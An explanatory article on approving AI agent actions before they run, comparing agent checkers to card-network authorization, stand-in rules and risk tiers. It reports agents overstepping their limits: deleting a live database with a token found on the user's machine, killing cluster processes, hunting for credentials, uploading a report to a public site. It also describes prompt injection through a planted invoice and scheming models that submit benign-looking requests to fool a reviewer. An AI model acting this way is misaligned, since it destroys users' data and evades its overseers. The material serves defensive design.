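# Approving AI agent actions before they run, under tight time limits

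## What it means to check an agent's action before it runs

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things such as run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages and move money. Each use of a tool is an action. Some actions do irreversible damage, so developers place a checker between the model's request and the tool to decide whether the action may run. The checker can be a fixed rule, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked), a slower model that reasons about the case, or a person. Card networks have done a similar job for decades, approving or refusing each payment while the customer waits.

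A check of this kind prevented a large accident inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs that a computing cluster runs as a unit. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Auto mode, the automatic approval system in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, flagged the commands before they ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The account is two sentences long, comes from the product's own announcement, and omits what task Claude was working on.

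PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had no check that stopped its coding agent in time. On April 24, 2026, the agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It hit a problem with a login credential and, to fix it, deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That volume held the live database. The database and its backups were gone in nine seconds, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports, and some rental firms could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. The founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent but could not stop it, according to *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database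 in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains how the deletion happened. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to delete the volume with a single web request. Railway would have held the deletion for 48 hours if a person had made it through the dashboard, but requests from programs got no such delay. Railway keeps separate off-site backups against disasters and later recovered the data, so the lasting loss was smaller than the first reports suggested. Crane had also written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but rules like that influence what a model does without blocking its tool calls.

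### Where the check sits

Agents work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model combines the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message that contains no tool call.

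Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model requests a test run, the software runs the tests, and three fail. The model then requests two files and receives their contents. Next it requests an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. It then writes to the user that the bug is fixed.

The model outputs text that names a tool and the tool's inputs, and other software acts on that text. A check can run between these two steps, before anything has changed. Anthropic's toolkit lets a programmer attach a function there (a "hook") that can allow the call, block it or rewrite it. If the hook blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

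The same gap exists in agents that do office work. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building such agents, pauses before each step and sends the planned call to Defender, Microsoft's security product, along with the outputs of earlier steps and details about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the call. Microsoft also checks searches of a company's documents this way, which makes sense because a search can retrieve data that a later step leaks.

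A single action can do a great deal. The PocketOS deletion was one request, and one shell command can chain together a dozen operations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that evaluates such a chain as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. A checker that examined only the last command would find only an instruction to run a file, which is usually harmless.

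### Before the action, or after it

A synchronous check makes the agent wait while it runs, finishes before the action takes effect, and can stop the action. After-the-fact review can only detect, limit or repair the harm. In Anthropic's toolkit, the agent waits for a hook to return by default, but a programmer can change a single setting to make the hook asynchronous, which lets the agent continue immediately. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* says that an asynchronous hook can write a log or send an alert but cannot block anything, "since the agent has already moved on."

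For a flawed code change, later review is often enough. The file changes immediately, but no customer runs the new code until somebody releases it, and version control (software that stores every earlier state of the files) can restore the old text. The review can therefore take as long as it needs. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the project folder without calling the classifier, partly because these edits can be reviewed later and partly to avoid delaying routine coding. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that coding agents produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, so automated review has to do part of the work. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a code-review model reads every internal pull request (a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main code) at OpenAI.

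Even when an edit doesn't need a synchronous check, later actions that use the edited code may each need one. Running the tests executes whatever the agent has just written, and a release puts it in front of customers.

A reviewer has much less to work with after a deletion or a leak. Deleted data may have a backup, as it did at Railway, but taking down a leaked document does not recall the copies other people have made. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted over 50 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude could not save a report to an internal drive, so it tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode checked the action before it ran, so it blocked the upload in time and asked the user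 what to do next.

Reviewing actions after they run also depends on someone looking soon. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two further incidents, which it rated "critical", until months after they happened.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as irreversible. That is a sound starting list, but reversibility depends on the system around the action as much as on the action itself. In the PocketOS incident in April, only a check before the call could have stopped the deletion. Railway has since changed its interface so that deletions requested by programs also wait 48 hours, which means a person who notices the next morning can still cancel one.

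### Why an agent does harm

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The most familiar is overeagerness, where the agent works toward the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work in a code project), and it issued a command to delete the remote copies, though the user may have meant only the local ones. This behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving.

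An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. Another case from the log seems to be this kind of mistake. An agent told to "cancel my job" tried to delete the job with the closest name, though that job could have been someone else's. The PocketOS agent failed in both ways, since it used a credential it happened to find and was wrong about what the volume held.

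The third cause is an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Microsoft describes a finance agent that automatically processes all email sent to an invoice address. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's internal documents and email back the results. Every step is within the agent's permissions, so ordinary access controls don't stop it. In this scenario, the check blocks the search before it runs.

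The last case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it described the system, and it tuned the classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, of which it had real examples.

Anthropic's position is that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This is largely reasonable, because a checker can judge the deletion without settling why the agent attempted it. However, the information it should use depends on the case. To recognise overeagerness, the checker must know what the user authorised. To catch a mistake, it needs facts about the environment, such as who owns the job. It helps against injection if the checker never reads the injected text, and against a misaligned model the checker should not rely on the model's own explanations.

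Blocking is weakest against the fourth cause. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, in which a second agent reviews risky requests from Codex. The paper cautions against treating this review as protection from a scheming model, because a model that hides its intent may submit a request that looks benign. Anthropic points out that a model with well-hidden motives still gets caught if the action itself breaks a rule. Both points are right, because an action check can catch harm only when it shows in the action.

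### Measuring errors and delay

A checker's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of unacceptable actions that it allows. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it stops.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions in a day, and 20 of them are harmful enough to stop. The checker lets 3 of those 20 through, so its miss rate is 3/20, or 15%. It also blocks 49 of the 980 acceptable actions, a false-block rate of 5%. The checker has now blocked 66 actions, 17 harmful and 49 acceptable, so a user who reviews the blocks will find that about three in four were mistakes. Because harmful actions are rare, even a low false-block rate can mean that most blocks are false alarms.

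Neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate means much alone, because a checker can get a miss rate of zero by blocking every action, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing every action. In practice, as Anthropic notes, the two rates trade off against each other.

Delay also needs two numbers, the average and the 95th percentile. If 900 of the 1,000 checks take half a second each and the other 100 take eight seconds each, the average delay is (900 × 0.5 + 100 × 8) / 1,000 = 1.25 seconds. The 95th percentile is the delay that 95 of every 100 checks stay within. Here it is eight seconds, the 950th delay when all 1,000 are sorted from shortest to longest. A designer who saw only the average might decide that two seconds is long enough to wait, and one check in ten would then finish too late.

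### Why slow checks get switched off

A checker that takes more time can judge better, because it can read more of the session, reason about it, look up who owns a file or ask somebody. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user intended, and such models usually take longer to answer.

Each check delays the action it reviews, and Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. At ten seconds each, 300 checks add 50 minutes to the task. Stopping to ask a person a question can delay the task even longer, because the agent waits until someone comes back to the screen.

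Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways Codex users get around this. Some switch to Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no limits. Some write exceptions that cover nearly anything, such as allowing every command that starts with "python", which lets Codex run any Python program. Others keep approving requests without understanding them. The team also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself in its "yolo" mode. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with permission prompts bypassed.

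A stricter check can therefore make a system less safe. If a slow checker misses only 5% of harmful actions but a quarter of users turn it off, the overall miss rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 100%, or about 29%, assuming those users' agents attempt harm as often as everyone else's. The quicker checker in the earlier example missed 15%, so it would do better as long as people left it on. Auto mode and Auto-review both try to avoid this problem by having a model handle most approvals, so that few reach the user. Both still take time, and Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with Full Access, Auto-review "sacrifices speed for security."

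## How card networks approve a payment in seconds

Shops can't switch off card approval when it is slow, and customers won't wait a minute at the till. Card networks therefore limit how long they wait for a bank's decision. If the bank doesn't answer in time, they follow rules that it chose in advance. In Canada alone, Visa handled 6.5 billion payments in 2024, worth US$68 on average, according to figures it published under the Bank of Canada's standards for payment systems (Visa, 2025).

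### One payment from start to finish

A card payment has four parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and the bank that issued the card (the issuer). Visa or Mastercard runs the network that links the two banks. The issuer normally decides whether to approve the payment, because it holds the account and knows the balance.

Suppose a customer buys $40 of medicine with a debit card. The terminal sends a request to the acquirer, which passes it to the network. In the debit card arrangement Mastercard describes, the network first checks that it can reach the issuer's processor, a company that runs card systems for banks. The processor checks the card number, expiry date, card status, chip data, spending limits and its own risk rules. Finally, it checks with the bank's system that the account holds $40. The answer returns to the terminal along the same route.

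Mastercard gives the processor seven seconds for all of this, and the processor gives the bank four. If the bank hasn't answered by then, the processor still has time to decide for itself.

An approval commits the issuer to pay, but the money moves later. In Canada, Visa settles payments between banks in daily batches, and its rules don't let an issuer revoke an approved payment on its own. The merchant can still cancel the sale, and the cardholder can dispute it.

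### Deadlines and refusals

Visa's published rules for April 2024 give an issuer ten seconds to answer a request from a shop and 25 seconds for a withdrawal at a cash machine (Visa, 2024). In Europe, the limit is five seconds for either. In the US, an issuer's answers must also average no more than five seconds over each calendar month, which keeps issuers from routinely taking close to the maximum.

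Outside Europe, Visa also requires merchants and acquirers to wait at least 15 seconds before giving up on a shop payment. That leaves at least five seconds after the issuer's deadline for Visa to decide and for the answer to reach the till. If an approval arrives after the merchant has given up, the merchant must send a reversal, a message that cancels the approval. Without it, the bank might hold the customer's money for a sale that never happened. Networks can also adjust the wait. A patent titled *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout* covers one way to give an issuer extra time.

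Mastercard keeps its full list of deadlines in separate technical manuals. Under its *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), if an issuer is late, the request goes to a backup that decides in the issuer's place. Issuers that are often unavailable can also face fines. In Europe, Mastercard rates an issuer's performance as substandard if more than 1% of its transactions fail in two months out of any six, counting time-outs, malfunctions and periods when the issuer has signed off. The fine starts at $15,000 and rises to $20,000 for a third violation.

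An issuer could meet every deadline and reduce its fraud losses by refusing anything doubtful, but this would hurt customers and merchants. Mastercard limits such refusals at cash machines. It requires credit card issuers to approve at least 70% of requests there, and it caps refusals by reason, for example at 10% for insufficient funds and 13% for a wrong PIN. These caps are a crude way to hold down the false-block rate because they count correct refusals too, but Mastercard can measure them without knowing which refusals were mistakes.

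Refusals also carry a reason code that indicates whether the merchant should try again. If the card is stolen or the account is closed, the issuer will never approve, and Visa forbids the merchant to resubmit the request for that card. If the account doesn't have enough money or the issuer's system is down, the merchant may try up to 15 times in 30 days. A blocked agent also tends to try again, so it would help to tell it whether the refusal is final.

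### Fraud scores in milliseconds

While a request is on its way to the issuer, the network can add a score for how likely fraud is. Visa's system evaluates more than 500 attributes of the payment in about a millisecond, according to the company's *Risk Essentials*, though its US site gives the number as "up to 400". Mastercard reported in February 2024 that its newer model, Decision Intelligence Pro, improves its score in less than 50 milliseconds. Visa has a separate score for attacks in which criminals test large numbers of card details to find ones that work. That score takes 20 milliseconds, according to a company announcement carried by FF News.

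The companies reported these speeds themselves, and the figures don't measure how often the scores are wrong. By these figures, scoring takes up very little of the time available. Even 50 milliseconds is 1% of the five seconds that a European issuer has.

Much of the work can happen before the payment. Visa's score draws on a profile of up to two years of the account's history, and the payment arrives as a short message with fixed fields. The model has to compare the payment with the profile, which is far less work than reading a long agent session and reasoning about what the user wanted.

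The score is advice, and the issuer combines it with its own rules and the state of the account. Since September 2025, issuers have also been able to place decision rules directly on the network through Mastercard's On-Demand Decisioning product (Mastercard, 2025).

### When the issuer doesn't answer

If the issuer can't decide in time, the network decides for it, which is called stand-in processing. According to Mastercard's guide for debit cards, the network does this if it already knows the issuer's processor is offline, in which case it doesn't send the request, or if it sends the request and gets no reply within seven seconds. The processor decides for the bank behind it under the same two conditions, but with a limit of four seconds, so a debit payment has two layers of backup.

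A stand-in rule is written in advance and decides in place of a checker that hasn't answered. For cards, the basic rule is a maximum amount for each kind of payment. Issuers can vary the amount by type of merchant and limit how many payments a card may make. Mastercard also applies daily cumulative limits to stand-in approvals.

Suppose an issuer allows $100 per payment and $250 per day on each card in stand-in. The network approves the $40 of medicine but refuses a $120 pair of shoes. If the customer has already spent $220 that day in stand-in, the network refuses the medicine too, because it would bring the total to $260. These limits cap the issuer's exposure at $250 a day for each card in use, even if the issuer knows nothing about the purchases.

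Some rules apply to particular cards. Visa requires issuers to list lost and stolen cards in its Account Screen, along with accounts Visa must always refuse or always approve and accounts with their own limits. Mastercard lets issuers share a spending limit for each card in advance. Issuers can also prepare separate settings for planned maintenance and for emergencies such as cyberattacks, when a bank may want much tighter limits.

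Security checks that don't need the issuer's computers continue during stand-in. Mastercard requires the backup to verify the cryptogram, a code that a chip computes for each payment and a copied magnetic stripe can't produce. A stolen card with a genuine chip passes this test, which is one reason the list of blocked cards matters.

The backup also needs a recent balance. Mastercard's processor can take it from the issuer's reply to each payment, from a daily file or from a separate update. It recommends using the replies because they give the newest balance. The separate updates cover balance changes made without a payment request, such as a bank fee.

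The issuer bears the loss on every payment that Mastercard's stand-in service approves. It can't avoid this by setting its limits to zero, because Mastercard requires limits at or above the network's defaults. In the European Economic Area, the UK and Gibraltar, an issuer may use a different network operator's backup, but the same minimum applies. The issuer therefore pays for decisions it only partly controls, which gives it a strong reason to stay online and keep its stand-in rules up to date.

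Once the bank's system is back, the processor sends a stored message for each payment it approved. The bank can then enter the payments and correct its balances. Messages about refused payments are optional. A bank that opts out of them will have accurate balances but won't learn which customers the processor turned away.

Mastercard has a further fallback, X-Code, for when neither the issuer nor the stand-in service can decide. In June 2026 it extended X-Code to payments that use a token, a substitute for the real card number, according to SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates*. The reply to the acquirer includes a code for who decided, so anyone who later investigates a bad approval can see which part of the system made it. *Stand-in Details*, a guide from the payment technology company Fiserv, lists separate Mastercard codes for X-Code, the stand-in system and an alternate route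 to the issuer.

Some requests have no stand-in. For example, Mastercard's backup can't handle a PIN change at a cash machine while the processor is unreachable.

### A model that imitates the issuer

Fixed rules refuse many good payments. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports that rule-based stand-in approved 67% of payments, while issuers approve 93% on average when they are online. Banks tend to set cautious rules because they can't judge each payment themselves while offline, and the rules treat every card in a range alike, whatever its history. When a large Canadian processor went down for eight hours in February 2019, stand-in refused all 600,000 payments sent to it.

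Smarter STIP, which Visa launched in October 2020, replaces these rules with a model that predicts what the issuer would have decided. Visa says most refusals come from things like a low balance or an activity limit, and only a small share from suspected fraud, so a model that looked only for fraud would approve many payments that the issuer would refuse.

The model's main input is the account's past payments, in order. Visa's engineers use a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. They trained it on six months of payments, billions in total, with separate versions for six regions. Most of the data came from ordinary days, because payments made during an outage have no issuer decision for the model to learn from. Issuers that join must still set parameters for it, and Visa's rules give these priority over the issuer's other stand-in settings.

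Visa reports that the models agree with issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time. But a rule that approved every payment would agree about 93% of the time, because that is the share of payments issuers approve.

By a rough calculation, the model's benefit is that it blocks far fewer acceptable payments than the old rules. Take 1,000 payments, of which the issuer would approve 930 and refuse 70. The old rules approve only 670, so they block at least 260 of the 930 acceptable payments, a false-block rate of 28% or more. A model that agrees with the issuer 95% of the time gets 50 payments wrong. Visa also reports that the model's approval rate is within 1% of the issuers' on average. If the two rates were equal, the 50 errors would split evenly. The model would block 25 acceptable payments, a false-block rate of about 3%, but it would also approve 25 of the 70 payments the issuer would have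 refused, or 36%.

Agreement above 95% would lower both error rates, and the true split may differ. But because refusals are rare, a model can agree with the issuer almost all the time and still miss a large share of the payments the issuer would refuse. Many of these missed refusals involve customers who go somewhat over a limit, and the bank can usually collect the money later. This may be a good trade for a bank, but the same miss rate would make a checker for database deletions useless.

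Building a similar stand-in for agents would also require a large record of good decisions to train on. OpenAI found with Codex that some users approve requests without understanding them, so a model trained on a log of user approvals, the most obvious source, would learn to copy those uninformed approvals too.

### Limits stored on the card

Chip cards can approve some payments with no connection to the bank, which is useful on a plane or during a network failure. The bank can't check these payments as they happen, so it stores limits on the chip when it makes the card.

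The chip counts its transactions and stores the count at its last online payment. The difference between the current count and the stored one is the number of payments since the bank last checked one. EMV, the technical standard for chip cards, allows a lower and an upper limit on this number. Above the lower limit, the terminal should try to contact the bank. Above the upper limit, it must refuse the payment if it can't reach the bank. Issuers can set similar limits on the total amount of these payments.

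Each issuer sets its own limits. If the lower limit is three and the upper is five, the first three payments can go through offline. For the fourth and fifth, the terminal tries to reach the bank, but the card may still approve them if there is no connection. The sixth needs the bank's approval. A successful online payment resets the count. The terminal also has its own limit on amounts, and under Mastercard's rules it must refuse a payment that can't be approved either offline or online.

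European law uses the same idea to decide when a contactless payment needs a PIN. European Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 allows payments of up to €50 without one. The bank chooses whether to limit these payments to €150 in total or to five in a row since the last PIN check.

These counters limit exposure by capping how many payments, or how much value, can go through while the proper checker is unavailable, whether or not a payment looks suspicious. A thief with a stolen card can make a few purchases before needing the bank's approval or the PIN. The equivalent for an agent would be a cap on how many actions it can take under stand-in rules before it must stop and wait, though a cap on the count protects little if the first action is the harmful one.

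### Fewer checks for providers with less fraud

European law generally requires customers to prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone, when they pay online. Each check slows the sale, and some customers give up. The law therefore lets a payment provider skip the check for payments it judges low-risk, up to a maximum amount that depends on the provider's fraud rate.

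For online card payments, a provider may exempt amounts up to €100 from the full check if its fraud rate is at most 0.13%, up to €250 if it is at most 0.06%, and up to €500 if it is at most 0.01%. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days. Both totals include payments that went through the full check, and stolen money still counts as fraud if the provider later recovers it.

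A provider with €10 million of online card payments in a quarter and €5,000 of fraud has a fraud rate of 0.05%, so it can skip the check for payments up to €250. If fraud rises to €8,000, the rate is 0.08%, above the 0.06% maximum for that limit. After two consecutive quarters above the maximum, the provider must fall back to the €100 limit. It also has to assess each payment as it happens, and it can't use the exemption if it sees warning signs such as unusual spending or malware on the customer's device.

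Visa has a similar rule for companies that authenticate customers on the issuer's behalf. Their monthly average fraud rate must be no higher than the rate for payments that issuers authenticate themselves. Mastercard also discourages issuers from demanding authentication too often. If an issuer demands it for more than 10% of the requests that carry an exemption from the acquirer, Mastercard automatically enrols the issuer in a service for handling such exemptions.

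This is the card industry's most attractive method for designers of agent checks, because it grants freedom based on a measured record and withdraws it when the record worsens. It is also the hardest to copy. A provider knows its fraud rate because cardholders report payments they didn't make, but an agent's operator would have to review past actions to get a comparable number. Even if reviewers found no harm, they would need to examine about 5,000 randomly chosen actions to be 95% confident that the harm rate was below 0.06%. The rate would also badly understate the damage if it counted a deleted database as one bad action among thousands.

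### What carries over to agents

Every payment request has the same fields, including the amount at stake. But an agent's action can be any command a computer accepts, and the command's text may not show what is at stake. For example, the PocketOS request named a storage volume, and a checker would have had to look up what the volume held.

Card payments and agent actions differ just as much in their possible losses. A card payment can't cost more than its amount, the account's limits cap the total, and disputes can return the money. Networks can approve payments on incomplete information because they know roughly what a mistake will cost and who will pay. Some agent actions can't be undone, and there are no shared rules for who bears the loss.

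Issuers and card networks can also find out which approvals were wrong, because cardholders read their statements and report fraud. They can then train their models on those reports. Refused payments are harder to judge, since nobody can be sure how they would have turned out. With AI agents, even approved actions can be hard to judge. If an agent deletes the wrong file and nobody opens it for a year, the mistake could go unnoticed all that time, because the log records the command as successful.

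When an agent pays by card, the payment goes through all the card checks described above. These checks can establish that the card is valid and the account has the money, but not that the user wanted the purchase, so the operator still needs its own check.

| Card practice | Does it carry over to agents? | Reason, or what has to change |
|---|---|---|
| A time limit with a stand-in rule behind it | Yes | Software can hold a tool call while it waits, but the rule has to depend on how much harm the action can do. |
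| Inner time limits shorter than outer ones | Yes | Otherwise the outer layer gives up before the backup can answer. Software should discard approvals that arrive late. |
| Reason codes that forbid or allow another try | Partly | A merchant can only resend the payment, while an agent can look for another route to the same result. |
| Caps on the number and value of unchecked actions | Partly | Counting works for any action. Value caps need a price, which a deletion doesn't have. |
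| A record of who decided, and a report to the absent checker | Yes | The report should include refusals as well as approvals. |
| Fraud scores in milliseconds | Only for simple, standard actions | Free-form commands often need a slower model that can read the context. |
| A model that imitates the absent decision-maker | Partly | It needs many careful past decisions, and its miss rate must suit the possible harm. |
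| Fewer checks for a good measured record | Only with regular review of past actions | Nobody reports most agent errors, and a low rate can hide one very large loss. |
| Losses assigned in advance, with refunds for disputed payments | Mostly no | Contracts can assign the cost, but they can't restore deleted data or recall a leak. |

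## Sorting actions into tiers by the harm they can do

Unlike card payments, most agent actions have no price, so a designer has to work out how much harm each could do before deciding how to check it. Actions that get the same kind of check form a tier. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends using the tiers to pause an agent for human review only where human judgment would change the outcome.

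### Listing and rating the actions

The designer should start with the agent's tools and list the operations each one allows, such as restarting a service or emailing a customer. The tools' names alone are a poor guide to harm, because an agent with a shell or a browser can do almost anything a person could do at the same computer. The list should also include credentials the agent can reach, since the PocketOS agent deleted a volume with a token it happened to find. Logs of earlier sessions usually include operations that nobody thought to list.

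Each operation is then rated on four factors: whether someone can undo it, how many people and systems it affects, how much is at stake, and whether it sends data or commands outside the systems the operator trusts. These overlap heavily with the factors in the Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026).

Even within the same folder, one deletion can be harder to undo than another. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that exceed their instructions on harmless tasks, gives the example of a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes the two junk files and asks about the rest. An overeager one also deletes an old settings file, which does lasting damage because that file holds the only copy of the login details for the live system.

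An action's reach can include people who never asked the agent for anything. In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, responded by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. ASD (2026) also recommended human approval. Most people would call booking a gym class low-risk, but a harmless task can include a harmful step, so each action needs its own rating.

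It helps to write down an example of each level of value at stake before rating any actions. Anthropic graded past Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a live database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. The scale mixes value with reach and reversibility, but its examples make two people more likely to give an action the same score.

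The same command can be routine or cause a leak, depending on whether the destination is inside the trusted boundary. For example, uploading code to a public repository instead of the team's private one may expose trade secrets. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories already linked to it. Anthropic explains that a company has to add its other repositories, storage and internal websites to the boundary, or the classifier will treat them as external.

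Averaging the four ratings would hide the most important one. An email to a customer costs nothing and reaches one person, but nobody can unsend it. Using the highest rating avoids this problem, but it also puts deleting a worthless temporary file in the strictest tier, because nobody can undo that either. A sensible compromise is to use the highest rating unless the designer knows that little is at stake. An action whose target is unclear should also get the highest rating. Similarly, if Claude Code's classifier can't determine which folder a forced deletion would remove, it blocks the command until the user or Claude gives the exact path.

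Some risks appear only when the agent makes the request. AWS suggests combining the fixed rating with signals such as how often the agent has made similar requests, the time of day and recent anomalies. For example, deleting one record may be routine, but the fiftieth deletion in a minute should move to a stricter tier.

AWS also recommends that ordinary code, such as a table of rules, make the final decision on the tier. A language model that reads the same web pages and emails as the agent might rate a dangerous request as safe because of text an attacker put there. Claude Code and Codex largely follow this principle. In both, fixed rules decide which actions go to a model, and the model then decides whether those actions may run.

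### What official guidance reserves for people

IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, payments and sending communications. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD and several partner agencies, calls for several agents to agree on a moderate-stakes action, and for a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Its examples of actions where an error could do serious harm are "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. According to TechInformed, the agencies also want requests to delete logs held until a person approves them. This is a good rule for any tier table, because an agent that deletes its logs removes the evidence for later review.

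"Network egress" means any traffic that leaves the network, so a rule requiring approval for all of it would send routine downloads to a person. Trębacz and colleagues list mundane network calls among the actions that already made Codex stop and wait in its default mode. Sorting traffic by destination works better. Internally, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex reach a list of expected sites, blocks a list of unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

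AWS's guidance is inconsistent on smaller changes. The security page quoted above requires one human reviewer even for low-risk writes. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets reversible low-risk actions run without approval and medium-risk ones run with a notification to an operator. It requires approval only for high-risk or irreversible actions. For a coding agent that edits files all day, only the tiered approach is practical.

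### Claude Code sorts by tool and location

Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in early 2026, had three tiers. The first covered tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and the second covered edits inside the project folder. Actions in both tiers ran without a model check. The third tier covered shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project folder and calls to outside services. These went to the classifier, a fast check backed by a slower one.

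By November 2026 the order had grown more detailed, as Anthropic sets out in its documentation. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It then approves reads and project edits, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The exceptions show where the simple tiers were too loose:

- Some files in a project control other software. They include the version history, the start-up files of the shell and Claude's own settings. Edits to these protected files go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them.
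- The first time Claude uses its file tools to read outside the project, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it.
- No allow rule can approve a standard delete command if Claude Code recognises its target as the whole disk, the user's home folder or the project folder itself.

Inside the classifier's tier, a long list of default rules sorts actions further. The classifier blocks releases to customers, mass deletions in cloud storage, new access permissions and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It allows Claude to install software that the project already lists, make read-only web requests, and delete jobs it created in the same session. Many of these rules depend on ownership, because an agent that deletes only what it made is unlikely to destroy anyone else's data.

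Most blocks are soft, meaning the user can lift them with a specific instruction. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the shared version history, but a direct request to overwrite it on a named branch does. The block on sending confidential data outside is hard, so no instruction lifts it in auto mode. To send the data, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

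### Codex sorts by whether an action leaves the sandbox

Codex runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change and whether it can use the network. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without review. The sandbox enforces the limits, so nobody has to predict what each command will do.

Codex must request approval for any action its current permissions don't allow. Under OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent decides on these requests, which include commands that need more access, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites in the browser. Some calls to outside tools also need approval, depending on the tool's labels and the user's settings. Requests to control a desktop application still go to the user.

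OpenAI's security team has added narrow exceptions for its own staff. Codex may run commands outside the sandbox without review to view proposed code changes and inspect the state of a computing cluster, because those commands only read data. Managed settings stop employees from switching the sandbox off.

When an agent runs a project's tests, Claude Code normally sends the command to the classifier, while Codex runs it in the sandbox with no check. Codex's approach is faster, and a faulty test can damage only what the sandbox contains. But the sandbox doesn't protect valuable files in folders that Codex may edit. If the clean-up agent in *Overeager Coding Agents* worked in such a folder, it could delete the only copy of the credentials without review. In Claude Code, the same deletion by shell command would go to the classifier, whose default rules cover it. Claude Code also has an optional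 sandbox for shell commands, and a designer can combine the two methods.

### From 10,000 actions to a million

Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to Auto-review instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

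Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, or a million in total. At OpenAI's ratios, its day would look like this:

| Outcome | OpenAI's snapshot | The company's day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Run in the sandbox without review | 9,280 | 928,000 |
| Go to the reviewer | 720 | 72,000 |
| Reviewer approves | 713 | 71,300 |
| Reviewer denies | 7 | 700 |
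| Agent continues by a safer route | 4 | 400 |
| Agent stops and asks a person | 3 | 300 |

The reviewer handles 50 requests a minute on average, and more at busy times. If people handled them at 30 seconds each, the work would take 600 hours a day, or 75 people on eight-hour shifts. The 300 remaining questions still need staff, but far fewer than 75.

These ratios won't hold everywhere, as OpenAI warns. An operations agent spends much of its time on shared servers, so it would leave the sandbox more often than a coding agent. If 20% of its actions left the sandbox, the company would need 200,000 reviews a day. The number of questions is especially uncertain because it is based on a count of three. If that count came from one random sample of 10,000 actions, the company should expect from about 60 to 880 questions a day.

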